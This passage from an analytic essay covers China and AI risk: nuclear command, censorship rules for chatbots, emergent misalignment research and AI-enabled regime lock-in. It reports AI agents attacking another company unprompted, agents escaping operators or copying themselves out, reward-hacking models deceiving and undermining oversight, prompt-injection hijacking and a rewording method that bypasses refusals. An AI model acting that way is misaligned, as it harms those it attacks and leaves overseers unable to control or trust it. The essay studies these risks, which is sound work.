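- Sensors then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as flashes, radiation and tremors.
- If the system found them and had lost contact with the General Staff, authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
- If those officers went ahead, special rockets would fly over the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

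Soviet planners also considered a version without the officers and rejected it. But the officers they kept would have had very little information beyond the machine's output. Supporters argued that the system made war less likely, since a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait out a doubtful warning. That argument has some force, although the Soviet government kept the system secret and so lost most of its value as a deterrent.

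Although China and the Soviet Union were both communist autocracies, Soviet nuclear policy in the 1980s was closer to American policy than to China's. Both the Soviet Union and the United States had prepared to retaliate if their leaders could not give the order. Eisenhower, for example, had authorised some American commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. China's leaders kept the decision to themselves, even though an attack that killed them might have left nobody to order retaliation. This makes it hard to predict an autocracy's choices about automation from its regime type alone.

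China's refusal to delegate authority over nuclear weapons is encouraging if it extends to machines. Fravel and Medeiros suggest that China may have kept the neutron bomb out of service partly because field commanders would have needed authority to use it. A Party that wouldn't trust its generals with such a weapon might not trust an AI agent with one either. But a leader who distrusts his generals might prefer a machine, and a policy of launching on warning of an attack leaves him less time to decide without one.

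### What Biden and Xi agreed in 2024

At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) that this statement took more than a year to negotiate, though he has some interest in presenting it as an achievement. He says that the Chinese are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that agreeing to the wording required Beijing to differ openly from Moscow, which had opposed similar language in international bodies.

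The statement had a diplomatic downside for China but no military one, because Chinese forces already needed an order from the Central Military Commission. The statement is therefore better evidence that Beijing will talk about the subject than that it will give anything up. According to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, no formal talks on the subject have followed, and Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin did not discuss AI in nuclear decisions when they met in November 2026.

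The statement also covers only the final decision. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) quotes Philip Reiner, who runs the Institute for Security and Technology in California, as saying that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape everything leaders rely on to decide whether to launch. A president or general secretary could formally keep full control and still act on false information. Outsiders can't easily check how close this is to happening, and SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that tracks the world's arsenals, describes growing uncertainty about how far states are building AI into their nuclear command systems.

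Chinese military researchers worry about American military use of AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, describes a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences suggest that AI and other technologies could cut the American decision process from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Others fear that American forces could strike a mobile missile as soon as it left its hiding place. The review does not show that AI can already find such missiles. But if Chinese planners believe it can, they have a reason to build more missiles and launch them sooner, so competition in AI could weaken what remains of China's nuclear restraint.

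Two Chinese military institutes published an analysis this year of how AI could amplify false data in nuclear decisions. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a related joint warning from American and Chinese experts that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network and leave either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. An AI agent that had escaped its operators could cause such a crisis even if neither government wanted one.

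### Why AI is harder to hold back from

A nuclear warhead does nothing until somebody uses it, so a country that guards its warheads and keeps its promises about using them has dealt with most of the danger they pose to others. AI agents can act without orders. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and a pledge by OpenAI's managers about how they would use AI would not have prevented it. A promise modelled on China's no-first-use pledge would limit misuse of AI but do little about loss of control.

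China's practice of storing warheads separately from missiles is more relevant, because it works even when people make mistakes. A developer can do something similar by running a model on machines with no outside connection. But a warhead in a depot still deters an enemy, whereas a model without internet access is useless for much of the work that customers would pay for.

Financial incentives also make restraint harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. Each extra warhead costs the state money and earns none, so nuclear restraint saved money and had few opponents outside the armed forces. AI improvements, by contrast, can bring in revenue, raise productivity and improve other weapons. No company lost customers when China chose not to deploy its neutron bomb. A government that shelved a leading AI model would face opposition from the developer, its investors, its host city and every ministry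 that hoped to use the model.

A country that seeks only assured retaliation can also stop building once it has enough warheads, as Deng told his Chilean visitor. There is no comparable point at which a country has enough AI. A rival with a slightly better model may gain an advantage in hacking or research, and the gap may grow if AI systems do much of the research. Beijing would find it easier to stop if it decided that any system beyond a certain level might escape everyone's control, since more capability would then be as pointless as a ten-thousandth warhead. The *Qiushi* article on human survival is a step towards that view, but the government has not adopted the view as policy.

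Governments would also find it hard to confirm that a rival was holding back. Sullivan points out that counting missiles is much easier than counting algorithms, let alone discovering everything an algorithm can do. Independent researchers found China's three missile silo fields in satellite images in 2021. A satellite can show a large data centre, but not whether the model inside it has learned to hide things from its developers. If a Chinese leader slowed AI development, he might get little credit abroad and no assurance that the Americans had done the same.

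The nuclear record is also a limited guide because China has never led in nuclear weapons. For about thirty years it accepted being far behind, at real risk to itself. Its leaders gave up on a small force when they thought American technology threatened their ability to strike back. If China led in AI by only a few months, it would have the same kind of worry about American technology that led it to build the new silos.

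## What political content rules do to Chinese models

China's nuclear restraint applied to weapons the state owned. Companies own China's leading AI models, so to hold back in AI, Beijing would have to tell them what they may build and release. It already does this for political content. Since August 2023, any company offering a chatbot to the Chinese public has had to make it follow the Party's political line and satisfy a regulator that it does before releasing it.

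These political content rules could change the risk of loss of control because they affect how developers train and test their models. They might lower the risk by giving developers practice in finding bad behaviour and training it out. They might also raise it, if a model that learns to hide facts about politics becomes less honest about other things.

### From a law to a pass mark

The main regulation is China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity, along with discrimination and violations of privacy. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment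 and register its algorithm. Officials can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a violation.

The first draft was stricter. It included a government review of every model and fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), according to The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism*. The final version applies only to services for the public, so a laboratory that develops a powerful model and uses it internally is exempt. This leaves a large gap in protection against loss of control, which can happen during internal use. The agent in the invented story worked inside its developer's company, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

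The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, provides the set of questions and the score that engineers need to test a chatbot for harm to the nation's image. TC260, the committee behind the loss-of-control framework, proposed the standard, and DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud were among the companies that helped draft it.

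The standard lists 31 risks, the first eight under core socialist values. The others concern discrimination, commercial wrongs, personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. None involves a model acting against its operator's wishes.

A developer that follows the standard has to do the following:

1. Check a sample from each source of training data before collecting from it and again afterwards. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", the developer can't use that source. It must then filter everything it keeps.
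2. Write at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks, and update them every month. In an assessment, testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all the risks.
3. Write at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers try at least 300 of each. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

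The last step stops developers from passing with a model that refuses every question about China. Such a model would score perfectly on the first group but fail the second, which has to include questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". To pass, a model has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it when they register services. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites an official count of 238 services registered in 2024. Enforcement continues after registration. From April to July 2025 the CAC, the internet regulator, ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. It reported afterwards that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content.

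It is less clear how strictly officials apply every part of the standard. The Georgetown University centre that translated it doubts that they can enforce its more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### How the political line gets into a model

A developer first trains a model to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Filtering removes some of what the Party dislikes, but never all of it. Training data meets the standard if at least 96% of a manual sample of 4,000 items is clean, so a collection of a billion documents could pass with up to 40 million unacceptable ones. Developers may also use foreign text if they combine it sensibly with Chinese text. Most large Chinese models have therefore probably learned a lot about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests.

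The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. Staff label answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and someone else must approve each label. This step teaches the model what to say, or refuse to say, about things it has already learned.

Separate programs then check what users type and what the model answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters on DeepSeek's servers that can interrupt or overwrite an answer about Tiananmen or Taiwan. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) sent politically sensitive questions to DeepSeek's R1 model through the company's servers and, for some, received only the error message "Content Exists Risk".

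The filters run on the company's servers, but fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when someone else runs the model. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested the R1 weights without any filters. The model still refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. It often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, which users can read, and then replied that it couldn't help.

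People can undo some of this censorship. Developers outside DeepSeek have fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to the questions it avoided, and others have edited the parts of the weights most closely linked to censorship. Both groups reported that the model refused fewer political questions and kept its other abilities largely intact. *Six misconceptions* concludes that R1's censorship can be changed, but is not a superficial layer that can simply be removed.

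### What researchers have measured

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time and DeepSeek 36%, while no American model refused more than 3% of the time. The Chinese models were not always less accurate when they did answer, but about 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely wrong, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models.

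Some of the wrong answers were fabrications. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so model weakness alone doesn't explain the overall pattern, though this particular error could be an ordinary mistake by a weak model.

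Pan and Xu don't claim to prove that regulation caused the difference. Their best evidence is ChatGLM, a Chinese model released just before the 2023 rules took effect, which refused only 10% of the questions. But ChatGLM came from a university, which might also explain its low refusal rate.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, designed a tighter experiment. They wrote lawful, peaceful requests on 18 topics, such as a request for help organising a petition. Each request came in several versions that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. If a model was simply cautious about politics, changing Washington to Beijing should have made no difference.

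| Who developed the models | Refused when set in China | Refused when set abroad | Refused when set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese companies | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Three American companies (four models) | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models also refused 60% of requests to organise people, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise people in support of the government. Chinese social media censors are similarly stricter about organising than about opinion, but the models were less tolerant of criticism than the censors, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone.

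Liu and colleagues found much weaker evidence that Chinese models are more cautious about politics as a whole. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider on harmful political requests than on other harmful requests. With only eight models, that difference could easily be chance, and it vanished when they left out two of the American ones. Their study is a preprint, and like Pan and Xu, they can't say whether regulation, training data or company policy produced the results.

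The form of censorship also depends on the language. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models deflected 23% of the time, compared with 2% in English. A tester who counted only open refusals would miss these deflections, such as answers that direct the user to official channels.

In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST (2025) reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American ones. iHLS, an Israeli security news site, reports that the test had 190 questions.

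The absolute rates were lower than "four times" suggests. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants buyers to choose American models, but its result is in line with the academic studies.

*Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, claims that models' alignment with Party ideology is "deepening with every new model", but the refusal rates above don't show a steady trend. BaiChuan's 2023 model refused far more often than DeepSeek's 2025 model, though DeepSeek's was wrong more often.

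Some models from Russia, another autocracy, also avoid domestic politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that GigaChat and YandexGPT very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian.

### Practice in correcting models

The strongest safety argument for the content rules is that they have made testing routine. A Chinese developer has to define what counts as a failure, write questions that provoke it, measure how often it happens, retrain the model and test again after every important update. It also needs staff to monitor the live service and a plan for emergencies. A developer that wanted to catch an agent deceiving its operators would take much the same steps.

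The CAC has also gained practice at overseeing AI companies. It has teams that audit their models, and it can keep a chatbot off the market. No American agency has comparable power. If China's leaders decided that loss of control was urgent, they could add questions to a test that companies already take, whereas Washington would first need a law.

Parts of the standard already help a little with loss of control. Developers must check models for backdoors, which are hidden instructions that make a model behave differently when triggered. They must also keep training computers separate from those that serve users. The stated purpose of this separation is to prevent data leaks and improper access, but it could also limit what a misbehaving agent can reach.

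Some state bodies began to address risks other than content in 2026. Issue #26 of AI Safety in China reports that the China Academy of Information Communications Technology, a government think tank that tests models, expanded its safety benchmark in February to cover deception and loss of control. In March, TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced systems.

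So far, these tests are mostly planned. The categories the academy announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of its new benchmark. The first results covered agents on phones and other devices, and many of those agents did not reliably refuse unsafe tasks.

There is also little sign that experience controlling political content has made Chinese models safer in other ways. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. American developers have more money and computing power to prevent this, so the comparison can't show that the content rules were useless. But DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack even though the company had helped write the content standard.

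The political restrictions can often be bypassed. Liu and colleagues used a program that rewords a refused request up to 64 times, until the model complies. This worked on 74.5% of the English requests that the Chinese models had first refused. Across all ten models, those that refused most often were no harder to get around, so a model can evidently pass a refusal test without reliably following the rule behind it.

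### What a political test leaves out

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, which affects how people read the content standard. Its drafters used "security requirements" in the English title, while the Georgetown translators preferred "safety" because most of the standard deals with accidents rather than deliberate attacks. Neither word conveys the political meaning. When a Chinese company announces that its model has passed a safety assessment, the examiners may mostly have checked what the model says about the Party and Taiwan.

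The China Media Project names Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, among the Western experts who think Chinese and Western ideas of AI safety are converging. Its researcher Alex Colville disagrees. He points out that ten of the 17 companies that signed China's domestic AI safety commitments in December 2024 also contributed to the content standard. He infers that the companies probably understood "safety" in the commitments to include and prioritize the Party's political security.

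Colville also found a set of sample test questions, sold as a supplement to the standard. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible terrorism. He then asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Alibaba's model named some, but those from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead.

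Sheehan and Singer are right that loss of control has entered Chinese policy documents, and Colville is right about what the standard tests. The two meanings can coexist, but only the political one has a pass mark that companies must meet.

Political content rules affect what companies work on. A company that fails to block a forbidden answer can lose permission to run its service, but it faces no specific penalty for failing to test whether its AI agents hide things. A sensible manager with limited staff would therefore work on blocking forbidden answers first. Nobody seems to have published figures on how Chinese laboratories divide their safety staff between political content and testing for deception, so it is unknown how much other safety work the rules displace. The amount may be small, because the people who label political answers mostly lack the skills to study deception in agents.

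The standard tests what a model says, not what an agent does. A 90% pass mark would also be unsuitable for testing loss of control, because even rare failures matter. Suppose an agent tries to copy itself to an outside server in one run out of 10,000. There is about a 90% chance that it never tries in 1,000 test runs. If the company then runs a million agents once each, it can expect about 100 attempts. To be 95% sure that the true rate is below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attempt, and the agents would have to behave the same way in tests as in real work.

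### Narrow training that spreads

In early 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a small amount of bad training can change a model's behaviour on subjects far from those it was trained on. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user about them. Nothing in the examples concerned ethics or politics. When the researchers asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes replied that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice.

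The researchers called this emergent misalignment. On a selected set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the insecure code alone didn't cause the change. The model seems to have learned to act like an assistant that would secretly sabotage its user.

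Later experiments have shown when this does and doesn't happen:

- In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans explains that sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, can also produce the effect. If the model writes insecure code only after a certain trigger word, the wider misalignment also appears only when that trigger is present.
- In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers got the same effect from bad advice in several fields, but not from good advice. Fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples removed it.
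- The OpenAI researchers also trained models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived people and undermined oversight more often.
- In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers gave four models different mixtures of text in their early training, then fine-tuned each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. All four became misaligned, including one that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI.

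Training a model to censor itself resembles these experiments in one important way. DeepSeek has trained R1 not to reveal what it has learned about events the company doesn't want discussed. When Qiu and colleagues tested R1 on 646 sensitive topics, its reasoning often included sensitive facts that its answers left out. Developers who want to catch a deceptive agent rely partly on reading its reasoning, which is useful only if the agent's answers and actions match it. If a model learned to give answers that don't match its reasoning on political subjects, and then did the same on other subjects, it would be harder to supervise.

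There are good reasons to doubt that this happens. Refusing to discuss a subject isn't lying about it, and nearly every American model refuses some requests too. Political answers are probably a tiny part of what a Chinese model learns during fine-tuning, and most of the rest is ordinary helpful work. Training on that kind of work was enough to reverse the damage in the OpenAI experiment. A model might also learn a much narrower lesson, like obeying Chinese law. Fabricated answers, such as the one about Liu Xiaobo, are more worrying than refusals because they resemble the bad advice in the experiments.

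The best-known evidence for a link is CrowdStrike's test of R1. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 coding tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer. Without these details, 19% of the code had serious security flaws. When the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did. CrowdStrike also found significantly worse code after mentions of Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and suggests emergent misalignment as a possible cause. Training in the Party's line might have given the model negative associations with these groups, which then affected its code.

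That is a guess, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, treats it as one. CrowdStrike didn't train any models to test it. The Tibet figure is also the largest rise CrowdStrike reports from 121 combinations of details, so it probably overstates the usual effect. With 250 runs per combination, chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise that large, but there could be other causes, such as training data in which names like Tibet and Falun Gong appeared alongside poor or unusual code. Writing worse code for a few groups is also very different from deceiving operators about everything.

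*Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) makes a similar argument about training models to deny having preferences or experiences, which many developers do. If the denials are false, it argues, emergent misalignment gives us a reason to expect the dishonesty to spread. This is also an argument by analogy, and it would apply to American models as much as to Chinese ones.

Censorship training could plausibly cause wider deception, but nobody appears to have shown that it does, and the size of the risk is unknown. A laboratory could test this fairly cheaply by training one copy of a model to refuse a set of political questions openly, another to answer them falsely and a third to answer them truthfully, then measuring how honest each copy is about unrelated subjects. Researchers could also compare R1 with the uncensored versions that others have made from it, although any difference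 might come from the extra fine-tuning itself.

### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States has also tried to influence the politics of AI models, though much less forcefully. On 23 July 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. The order particularly criticises "diversity, equity and inclusion", and cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founding fathers.

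American models have political leanings. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and judged how favourable each description was. They found differences between models from China, Russia, Arab countries and the West, and also among American models, which disagreed over progressive values. American companies were therefore already making choices that affected their models' politics, and the order gives them a financial reason to change those choices.

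The order calls for truthfulness, so as written it pushes models in the opposite direction from China's rules, but its effect depends heavily on who decides what is neutral. The order lists systemic racism and unconscious bias among the ideas it opposes, and social scientists study both. A developer eager for government contracts might train its model to avoid evidence on these subjects, which would raise the same unanswered question about whether the habit spreads.

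The two governments differ far more in what they can do to a developer that refuses. An American company that breaks the order's terms can lose its federal contract and may have to pay for replacing the model, but it can still sell the same model to everyone else, and it can go to court. A Chinese company that won't meet the content rules can't legally offer its chatbot to the public.

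## Permanent lock-in of a regime's values

A later government in Beijing could repeal today's political content rules. Very capable AI might let a ruler lock in his values permanently by preventing any later government from repealing his rules. He would need reliable, obedient AI to do this, and the same reliability and obedience prevent loss of control. An authoritarian leader who kept AI under control could therefore make lock-in more likely.

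### What has ended dictatorships so far

In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century, which tried to control almost every part of their subjects' lives, didn't last. By his definition, Mao's China was totalitarian and became merely authoritarian under Deng Xiaoping.

Caplan thinks these regimes could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because he started a war and lost it. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were very secure even while millions of their subjects starved. The systems changed when new leaders were no longer willing to do what was needed to keep them. Nikita Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng in effect returned farming to private hands. In a 2010 Econlib blog post,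 Caplan argues that Stalin, in Mikhail Gorbachev's place, would have kept the Soviet Union going by murdering a few million people. Nobody can test that, but North Korea's ruling family did survive a terrible famine in the 1990s.

Leaders lose faith partly because they travel and see that people in freer societies are richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as communist Albania did, but then it falls behind in technology and military power. Caplan concludes that totalitarian states must choose between contact with the outside world, which erodes the next generation of leaders' faith, and isolation, which weakens the state.

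China today has a milder version of this problem. Caplan notes that authoritarian regimes can offer their people reasonable prosperity, so the outside world is less demoralising to them. Millions of Chinese students have gone abroad since the 1980s, and the Party is still in power. Authoritarian rule has also lasted longer than totalitarian rule, so a ruler in Beijing would start from a more stable position than Mao did.

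### How AI could remove each threat

Succession is the hardest problem for a ruler who wants his values to outlive him, and some rulers have tried to delay it by prolonging their lives. According to Stephen Clare's *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, Kazakhstan's former president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, spent millions on longevity research that reportedly produced a yogurt drink, and North Korea's founder, Kim Il-sung, had blood transfusions from young Koreans.

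AI doesn't age, so a ruler could order it to pursue his goals after his death and give it control of the army and the surveillance system. Or he could leave people in office and give the AI a veto over who joins the leadership. Mao purged Deng twice, but Deng was leading China a little over two years after Mao died. An AI that kept enforcing Mao's judgement could have kept Deng out.

AI could also make popular revolt less effective. Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make regimes last longer, because police states already kept whole populations afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Replacing workers with AI would matter more. In August 1980, strikes at Polish shipyards forced the communist government to accept an independent trade union, because it needed the shipyards and they could not run without the strikers. If AI systems did most of the work, a strike would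 do the government little harm.

Whether a revolt succeeds often depends on whether soldiers and police obey. In 1989 East Germany's leaders didn't use the army against protesters, while Romania's army changed sides. China's leaders used force in Beijing that June and, as The New York Review of Books put it, "made it stick". A military court imprisoned Xu Qinxian, who commanded one of the army's best units, for refusing to lead his troops into the city, but other commanders obeyed. A ruler can't know beforehand how many officers will refuse, and that uncertainty gives him a reason to compromise. Armed drones that always obeyed would remove the uncertainty.

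Officials can defect too, by leaking documents, losing files or warning a suspect. A government needs thousands of censors, clerks and police officers to carry out a purge, and each of them can quietly do it badly. AI could take over much of this work.

China's nuclear weapons already make foreign conquest a small danger. AI could do more to protect the regime from foreign competition and ideas. If AI systems produced a steady supply of inventions, an isolated country might no longer fall behind, and Caplan's dilemma would disappear.

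A more extreme possibility is that the leading state uses AI to dominate every other country. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who co-edited the book, suggested in a 2006 paper that a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might allow this. Caplan answers in a footnote that a country is very unlikely to keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. The present gap of six to seven months between American and Chinese models partly supports him. But six months might be enough if AI systems were doing most of the research by then and the leader pulled further ahead every week.

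### Keeping values fixed for centuries

Successors have always been able to reinterpret the values a ruler wrote down, because a text alone can't prevent a misreading. The Chinese Communist Party, for example, kept Mao Zedong Thought in its constitution while it dismantled Mao's collective farms.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, would solve this problem. It could store a detailed description of almost any set of values without losing information, and apply those values to new situations as the founders intended. They think institutions built on AGI could pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

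Digital storage makes such long periods conceivable. Suppose a file has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a year. A ruler could keep several copies and restore them all each year to whatever version most of them agree on. With three copies, the chance that most are corrupted in the same year is about 1 in 3,400. With nine copies, it is about 1 in 80 million. This works only if the copies fail independently. A flaw shared by all the copies, or a saboteur with access to all of them, would defeat it.

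Finnveden and colleagues claim that lock-in would be technically feasible and do not forecast that it will happen. Holden Karnofsky relied on lock-in in a series of essays arguing that this could be the most important century in history, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

The published probabilities are guesses:

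- 80,000 Hours puts the chance that technology makes lock-in possible over roughly the next century at 25%, the chance that somebody then tries at 25%, and the chance that the attempt succeeds at 5%. Multiplying these gives about 0.3%.
- Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He raises this to 25% if the number of countries falls to one, and cuts it to 0.1% if the number doesn't fall at all.

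The two estimates cover different periods and outcomes, and Caplan made his long before today's AI. An earlier version of the 80,000 Hours article apparently put the chance of permanent totalitarian control of the world at about 1 in 30,000, so such estimates can change a lot without any new event.

Neither estimate assumes that an autocracy is leading in AI. If one were, the technology worked, and the ruler tried to entrench himself, the first two steps in the 80,000 Hours calculation would be certain and only the 5% would remain. Even that would probably be too low, because 80,000 Hours chose a low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist, and the rest of the world would be weaker if it were behind in AI.

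### Obedience and the people it replaces

An authoritarian ruler can permanently lock in his values only if his developers solve alignment. If his AI pursues its own goals instead, he loses control, and his values are lost along with everyone else's. Research that makes AI reliably obedient therefore helps prevent loss of control but also makes it easier for a ruler to lock in his values. This complicates the case for helping Chinese laboratories with alignment, although the same research also makes an American president's AI more obedient.

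Permanent rule would also need much more reliable AI than ordinary use does. An AI system with a 0.1% chance each year of drifting from its instructions would have only a 37% chance of staying faithful to them for a thousand years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk of drift would have to be about 1 in 9,500. Developers can't measure failure rates that low today, and a ruler who wanted lock-in would have to commit to a system long before anyone knew whether it met this standard.

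Once the ruler died, the arrangement would itself be close to a loss of control. Nobody alive would direct the AI, and it would be designed to resist anyone who tried to change its goals. The ruler would have chosen this, but the people living under it would have no more say than if the AI had escaped. They also couldn't repair it. If a small mistake by the developers had left the AI with a slight misunderstanding of what the ruler meant by order or loyalty, restoring its goals from stored copies every year would preserve that misunderstanding.

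Trying to make a regime permanent could also cause an ordinary loss of control. A ruler most wants to replace the people who might refuse his orders, and they are often the ones who could notice a failing system or switch it off. A police officer who might warn a dissident might also report that the targeting software had started to pick the wrong people. In the invented story, the engineer who noticed the unexplained bills was useful because she wasn't part of the system she was paying for.

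Copies of an AI model are a poor substitute for people in catching faults, even if each copy is as observant as a person. If ten people each have a 20% chance of noticing and reporting a fault, independently of one another, there is an 89% chance that at least one does. If ten copies of one model replace them, and all the copies miss the same faults, the chance falls to 20%. A regime could use several different models, but models trained on similar data may share blind spots, and a misaligned model might have reason to hide another's misbehaviour.

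The ruler would ideally wait until the AI had proved itself before dismissing anyone. But a ruler who fears a coup may see waiting as the greater risk. He would also be tempted to judge the system by its loyalty. A model can pass tests of political obedience, such as those China's content rules require, without being honest about what it does.

Democracies can make the same mistake to save money or to keep up with an enemy. But their governments have less reason to replace people for fear that they might disobey, and courts and legislatures give some of those who disobey legal protection. That protection is incomplete, since elected governments have still tried to get rid of troublesome inspectors and officials.

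### When a safer autocracy would be worth having

Someone could believe that an autocracy would be less likely to lose control of AI and still prefer a democracy to lead. The choice depends on how much safer the autocracy would be, and on how good the future would be under each if people kept control.

Call the chance of losing control pA if an autocracy leads and pD if a democracy leads. Call the value of the future if control is kept vA under an autocracy and vD under a democracy. If losing control leaves a future worth nothing, an authoritarian lead is better only if:

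(1 − pA) × vA > (1 − pD) × vD

Suppose, for illustration, that vD is 1 and vA is 0.6. If a democracy has a 20% chance of losing control, its lead has an expected value of 0.8. An autocracy's lead would be worth only 0.6 even if it were certain to keep control, so no gain in safety could make it the better option. If the democracy's chance of losing control is 50%, its lead is worth 0.5, and the autocracy's is better if its own risk is below about 17%, a third of the democracy's.

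The table gives the highest risk an autocracy could run and still be the better leader, with vD fixed at 1.

| Value of an authoritarian-led future | Democracy's risk is 20% | Democracy's risk is 50% | Democracy's risk is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 44% | 78% |
| 0.6 | Never better | 17% | 67% |
| 0.3 | Never better | Never better | 33% |

People who think a democracy would probably keep control should therefore care mostly about who rules afterwards, while those who think it would probably fail should care more about which country is more careful. If the risk of losing control is 80%, even a modest gain in safety could outweigh a large difference in values. But if alignment is so hard that care can't help, the risk is the same whichever country leads (pA = pD), and the country with the better values is the better leader at any level of risk.

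Any estimate of the autocracy's risk must also include failures that happen after its laboratories finish developing a model. A regime might test new models more carefully than OpenAI does, then give them control of the police and the army to replace people it considers unreliable. Its overall risk could then be higher even though its laboratories were safer.

The formula counts every loss of control as a total loss, which may be wrong. Some people think a runaway AI might leave humanity alive in reduced circumstances, which would weaken the case for accepting a worse government to avoid losing control. If that future were worth 0.2, a democracy's risk would have to exceed 50%, rather than 40%, before an autocracy with a vA of 0.6 could be better.

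### Whether regimes would soften anyway

The same vA can describe different sets of possible futures. A value of 0.6 could mean that every authoritarian future is worth 0.6. It could also mean a 50% chance that the regime softens until its future is as good as a democracy's, which is worth 1, and a 50% chance that it locks itself in, which is worth 0.2. If the chance of lock-in were only 10%, vA would be 0.92. If the democracy's risk were 50%, an autocracy would then be the better leader as long as its own risk was no more than 46%.

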